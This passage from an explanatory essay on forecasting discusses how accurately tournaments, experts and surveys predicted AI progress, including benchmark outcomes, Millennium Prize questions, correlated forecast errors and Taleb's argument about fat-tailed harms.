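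As individuals, neither group beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about improbable events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. The result is only weak evidence that forecasters overrate unlikely events. Suppose a tournament has ten independent questions about events that each have a 5% chance. About 60% of the time, none of the events happens, and a rule that calls all ten impossible gets a perfect score. A forecaster who correctly says 5% each time loses to the rule in those cases but has a better expected score.

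Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it also beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely forecast benchmark results more accurately over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows.

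| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
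| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the starting benchmark scores were soon out of date, because OpenAI's o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The benchmark forecasts were still good, except on Cybench. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were much worse. Revenue was almost double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast level.

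The revenue forecasts seem to have missed because respondents misjudged the trend. The survey's starting figure included a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents who gave reasons assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. The medians don't show whether anyone neglected the possibility of $30 billion, because a forecaster with a median of $16 billion could have given it a 20% chance or none.

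Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had thought it would be hard for a model to help create a truly new threat, and they gave too little thought to the other way of meeting OpenAI's definition, which was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. This resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people judged an outcome by the routes that came to mind.

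### A proof that doesn't count yet

In late summer 2025 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. The community behind the proof checker Lean verified it the next day, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

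The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though this looks like a 10% event coming true, because of how the question defines "solved". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must have declared the problem solved. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If the AI only assisted, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

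A proof released in November 2026 can't meet the two-year condition before late 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute has also decided a computer check isn't enough, because mathematicians must understand the proof too.

Mayland gave the 2027 date a 2% chance because of the waiting period. He gave 40% by 2030, about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters, and 80% by 2040. The waiting-period rule greatly affects the scores. If the 2027 question resolves "no", the median expert's 10% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.02 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.0008. If the question had been about a verified proof, the same forecasts would have scored 1.62 and 1.92, close to the worst possible.

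The median of 10% therefore can't show by itself that experts neglected an unlikely outcome, because someone who expected AI to find a proof could still give a low forecast because of the two-year waiting period. In their written reasons, many people with low forecasts cited this wait, and others thought that current systems lacked the creativity for such problems. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Recent events have clearly refuted these doubts about AI's ability.

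The 2030 question is still open. A "yes" requires publication by the end of 2028 and prompt recognition, but in the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the Clay Institute took about seven years to recognize the solution. Experts who gave high probabilities often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems within eighteen months. In September 2026, about two months after that period ended, OpenAI rather than DeepMind announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The Clay Institute called that problem "apparently" settled.

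### One mistake or many

Several errors could explain why AI surprised forecasters. They may have misjudged one trend, so that their forecasts erred in the same direction on every question that depended on it. Their distributions may have been too narrow, which would produce surprises in both directions. Or they may underestimate rare outcomes in general, in which case events they call 5% likely would happen more than 5% of the time, even in unrelated fields.

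A misjudged trend best explains the 2022 tournament results. In all four AI surprises, progress was faster than forecasters expected. A general reluctance to expect change would have led them to expect too little change in climate technology as well, but they expected too much. The early claims of certainty in the Good Judgment Project are the best evidence that forecasters' distributions are too narrow. The evidence that forecasters generally neglect rare outcomes is much weaker. The 2022 participants answered many questions about improbable events, and most of those events did not occur.

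If the AI questions share a trend, the superforecasters' four misses are much weaker evidence against them than four independent misses would be. Multiplying their four probabilities gives 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against their forecasts if the questions were independent. But the outcomes could have been so closely linked that all four happened whenever the least likely did, and the joint probability would then be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the superforecasters' probability. Those ratios multiply to odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the questions are independent, but the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1 if the questions amount to a single one. Epoch AI found that scores on its five benchmarks were quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability.

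Each explanation calls for a different correction. If A decided that people neglect unlikely outcomes, A might move each probability a fifth of the way toward an equal share. If A decided that people underrate the pace of AI, A might instead move a fifth of each band's probability up to the next band.

| Scenario | A now | After correcting for neglect | After correcting for a misjudged trend |
|---|---|---|---|
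| Stall | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Steady | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| Fast | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| Explosive | 10% | 12% | 15% |

Both corrections raise the probability of explosive progress, but one raises the probability of a stall and the other lowers it. The tournament evidence supports the last column more than the one before it. However, it may not justify either correction, because the surprises come from 2022 forecasts and A has seen how those turned out. The 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts were much closer to the actual results, and LEAP's experts have since raised their probabilities for very large effects. If A's 10% already reflects all this, raising it would count the same evidence twice.

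### Small risks over long periods

Most tournament questions resolve within a year, but small risks add up over longer periods. If the years are independent, a 1% yearly risk becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, over a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast such risks add up in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. People may judge how dangerous something is and then give much the same probability for five years as for twenty-five. Someone who gives an AI breakthrough a 10% chance within five years, and thinks the yearly chance is constant, should give it 41% within twenty-five.

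Tetlock and his co-authors tested experts' long-range forecasts using questions he had asked in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. By 2022 the 25-year forecasts could be scored, and specialists had done better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers also consider the danger that specialists overstate risks because their own importance depends on them. They say that they had few participants, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale. Still, the results show that some forecasts of rare changes can be informative decades ahead.

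### How bad, as well as how likely

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks that tournaments ask the wrong question about extreme events. He refused to take part in the intelligence agencies' forecasting programme for this reason. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, point out that a yes-or-no forecast gives the probability that a quantity exceeds some threshold K, but the harm depends on how far it goes beyond K. If P(x) is the probability of exceeding x, the expected harm from events above the threshold is

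K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upward.

The first term counts every event as if it only just crossed the threshold. The integral adds the rest, which can be much larger when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning probability falls slowly as event size increases. In the standard case, the probability of exceeding x is P(K) × (K/x)^α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a fatter tail.

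If forecasters agree on a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, multiplying the threshold by the probability gives 100,000 expected deaths. The full calculation also depends on the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

| Tail index | Expected deaths from pandemics above one million |
|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 |
| 1.5 | 300,000 |
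| 1.1 | 1.1 million |
| 0.5, with deaths capped at 8 billion | about 18 million |

Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemics well below 1, where the formula gives no finite answer unless someone sets a cap. A perfect score on the yes-or-no question would not help anyone choose between the rows. Taleb and colleagues add that small errors in a probability can become large errors in size. With an index of 0.5, a threshold must be four times as high to halve the probability of exceeding it.

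Taleb and colleagues were replying to a paper that Tetlock and two colleagues published in 2022. By their account, Tetlock's side argued that yes-or-no probabilities and full distributions are complementary rather than rival approaches, and that tournament forecasts can give information about extreme risks. Tetlock's side also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategy for hedging against crashes. Taleb and colleagues reply that one trading record proves nothing about a mathematical claim. They also ask whether moving the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a decision.

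The difference between a 5% and a 10% probability would not matter if the threshold for acting were 16%, but it matters greatly to the ministry in the running example, which buys its preparations above 7%. Taleb's formula also partly supports Tetlock, because it integrates the probabilities of exceeding higher and higher levels of harm. A tournament could ask for the probability of more than one million, ten million, a hundred million and a billion deaths, and the answers would trace the tail of the distribution.

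Forecasts of unlikely catastrophes are hard to check. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-range record doesn't show whose estimates of these risks to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede part of this in their paper on existential risk, which describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the task of estimating such risks, because feedback is slow and the stakes are extreme.

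A's table has the weakness that Taleb describes, since "explosive" covers every pace from four times the baseline upward. The ministry assumed that its £7 million of preparations would save £100 million in any explosive future. If the saving instead grows in proportion to the pace, starting at £100 million for four times the baseline, and the tail index is 1.5, the average explosive future runs at twelve times the baseline and the average saving is £300 million. The preparations are then worth buying if the probability of an explosive future is above 2.3%, so even B's 5% is enough. A fifth of the expected saving comes from futures above a hundred times the baseline, which have a probability of 0.08% under A's 10% and this tail index.
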